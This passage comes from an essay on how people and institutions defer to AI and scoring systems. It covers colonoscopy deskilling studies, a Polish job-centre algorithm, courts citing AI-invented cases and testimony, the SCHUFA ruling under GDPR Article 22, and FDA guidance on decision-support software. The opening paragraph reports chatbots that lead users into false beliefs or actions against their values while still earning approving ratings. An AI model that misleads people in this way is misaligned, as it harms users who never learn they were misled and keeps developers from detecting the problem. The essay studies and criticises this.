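The user ratings are perhaps the most useful result for anyone designing an oracle. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. Users misled by a chatbot don't know it, so the developer can't learn of the problem from their ratings.

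In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, problem cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether people were deferring more or whether better models had given them fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of the ratings.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

People who lose the skill to judge without a machine have less choice about deferring to it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

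A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a drop of 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

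Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed to the drop. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for several differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that tracks adenoma detection.

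| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group performed detectably better or worse after using AI than before. But the experienced doctors had found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The results for the experienced group are also statistically consistent with a drop of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

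Learning with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with the software later got better results, though the study included only six doctors. These studies make skill loss a reasonable worry, but they don't establish it. None of them covers the decade or more over which a profession might lose the ability to work without AI.

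### Scores that advise and scores that decide

Hospitals mostly use the intensive-care system APACHE and its successors to compare their death rates with the rates expected for patients that ill, and researchers use them to describe the patients in a trial. These uses are more modest than dictating clinical decisions, which Friedman and Kahn feared APACHE would come to do. They also suit the score, which is more informative about groups than about individuals. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 20 per cent, about 20 of them will die, but a doctor can't tell from the score which ones.

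Another medical score, MELD, did acquire real power. Since 2002, the United States has used it to rank most adults waiting for a liver transplant by their estimated risk of dying within three months. The transplant system adopted MELD as a public rule, and people have argued about the formula and revised it since. Everyone can see when a score gains authority this way, which makes it much better than the process Friedman and Kahn described, in which doctors gradually stop arguing with the score.

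Doctors also ignore a lot of machine advice. In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the warnings. Overriding them was often right, because many were irrelevant to the patient, but a doctor who dismisses every warning by reflex uses little more judgment than one who obeys them all.

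From 2014, a computer in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, so officially the computer only advised them. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100, partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. Sotala and Yampolskiy's theoretical reasons for deference are similar. The government scrapped the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against part of its legal basis.

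The clerks might have overridden the computer so rarely because they agreed with it, but it would be remarkable if they had agreed with a short questionnaire more than 99 per cent of the time. The comparison with the prescription warnings suggests that behaviour depends less on a general attitude to machines than on how often the advice is obviously wrong and how much trouble it is to reject.

Surveys of trust in AI are a poor guide to how much people defer to it, because people can distrust AI in general and still not check what it tells them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60 per cent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose and treat them. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, fewer than half were willing to trust AI. Yet about two-thirds of the employees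 who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

### Judges and government lawyers

Most of the well-documented cases of officials relying on chatbots come from courts, because court papers are public and the opposing side has a reason to read them closely.

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, was deciding whether an autistic child's health insurer had to waive fees for his therapy. He asked ChatGPT whether the law exempted such children from the fees. The answer was yes, and he quoted the exchange in his ruling for the child. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found no breach of the child's or the insurer's rights, because the judge had reached his decision by ordinary legal reasoning before he used ChatGPT. The court also called for guidelines on how judges should use AI. A lower court had already ruled for the child.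 This famous case is therefore weak evidence of deference, although the only evidence that the answer made no difference is the judge's own written reasoning.

In a more serious case, a federal judge in Mississippi, Henry Wingate, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education in July 2025. According to Tangermann, in *Judge Accused of Using AI to Issue Garbled Ruling*, the order misquoted the law and named plaintiffs who had nothing to do with the case. Lawyers asked the judge to clarify, and he replaced the order with a corrected one that still cited a 1974 case nobody could find. That October he told a US senator that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the original order, which had gone out before the usual review. A year later, an appeals court threw out his later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge,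 according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*.

The judge relied on his clerk, who trusted Perplexity, so the judge himself need not have trusted the software. An institution can come to rely on an oracle in this way even if the person in charge never consults it and might have been suspicious of it if they had.

In July 2026, Judge Hala Jarbou looked up an appeal ruling, *Taylor v. Hott*, that US government lawyers had quoted in opposing a detained immigrant's petition in Michigan. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reproduces her findings. The page the lawyers cited belonged to a case about commercial arbitration, and no federal case contained the words they quoted. She concluded that AI had probably invented the ruling. She imposed no penalty,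 and the petition had already become moot for other reasons. But a veteran federal prosecutor lost his job that year over an AI-generated brief, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Rips DOJ Goons Over Embarrassing Blunder*.

People in these cases seldom explain why they didn't check, but one private lawyer gave a reason. Stephen Aarons, who had practised criminal law for more than 40 years, gave ChatGPT the trial record of a client convicted of murder and filed an appeal containing testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. According to 24tv.ua's *Адвоката наказали за использование ложных показаний, полученных от ChatGPT*, he told the New Mexico Supreme Court, which fined him $5,000, that he had considered the output reliable because lawyers and doctors used AI so widely. Many of them may have trusted it for the same reason.

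These cases show that even the easiest kind of error to catch can get past several professionals. Anyone with a legal database can find out within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist. An official who asks a chatbot whether a policy will reduce homelessness has no similar record to check the answer against, and an opponent may never see the memo she writes using it. The cases don't show how often officials defer to chatbots.

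### When European law treats a score as a decision

Lawmakers have had to decide when advice counts as a decision, because many legal protections apply only to decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that national law authorises.

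This rule would seem not to apply to a company that only sells advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. After a lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and said its customers made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. They pointed out that otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't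 know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This ruling is probably the closest the law has come to recognising de facto authority. The court looked at what usually happens once the score arrives, rather than at who formally decides. The result rests on a finding of fact about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If banks had gone against the score in half of all cases, the same software might have counted only as advice. An oracle's legal status could therefore change because its users had become less critical, even if the oracle stayed the same.

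The test is hard to apply in less extreme cases. If a bank refuses 90 per cent of applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the score, or they may be studying each applicant's debts and reaching the same conclusion. The refusal rate is the same either way, and banks have no particular reason to record what their staff thought before seeing the score.

The remedy also relies on people. Where the law permits an automated decision, the applicant can generally give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. This helps if the reviewer has the time, information and permission to disagree. If he only looks up the score and repeats it, the review just delays the result. European regulators' guidance says that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision. That authority may not be enough, since the Polish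 clerks had it too.

Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals. It would apply to an oracle that scored benefit claimants, but not to one that a minister consulted about how large the benefits budget should be.

### The American exemption for advice a doctor can review

By contrast, US law has since 2016 exempted software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, sets them out. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information and support a professional's decision. Finally, its makers must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

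The European court considered what banks actually did with a score, whereas the American exemption depends on what the makers intend and what the software lets a doctor do. A product can therefore satisfy it before any doctor has used it. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting the last condition by disclosing details such as which patients the software is for, what information it needs and, in plain language, how its makers developed and tested it. These disclosures are useful, but a doctor still has to read them. If she sees 30 recommendations a day and needs five minutes to review the basis of each, she will spend two and a half hours on reviews.

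The FDA recognizes that people may not check a system's answers. Its guidance refers to automation bias and says that a doctor who has to act quickly may be unable to review a recommendation independently. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack can be exempt from regulation, but software that estimates the risk over the next 24 hours can't. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the FDA's concern controversial and criticizes the agency for supporting it only with a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan is better evidence for the concern. The trial also suggests that the FDA may put too much weight on urgency, because those doctors had more than ten minutes per case.

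The 2026 guidance relaxes one requirement of the 2022 version, under which software generally had to offer a doctor more than one option. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This spares doctors from reading through inappropriate alternatives, but the software determines which alternatives are worth showing. If people follow a single definite answer more readily than a set of options, as the experiments hint, the change also favours the kind of advice that doctors are least likely to question. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the agency issued the first version of this guidance in January without asking for public comment, and its commissioner presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

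Software intended to advise patients or their carers, by contrast, generally counts as a medical device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. This makes sense, because a patient is less able than a doctor to review the basis of a diagnosis. But a product's status depends on its maker's intended use, and a company can sell a general chatbot without claiming any medical purpose. The guidance barely covers such products, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists consumer tools and AI among its gaps. The maker of a chatbot that patients consult may therefore not have to show anything, even though the maker of a hospital's diagnostic program may have to show that a doctor could check its reasoning.
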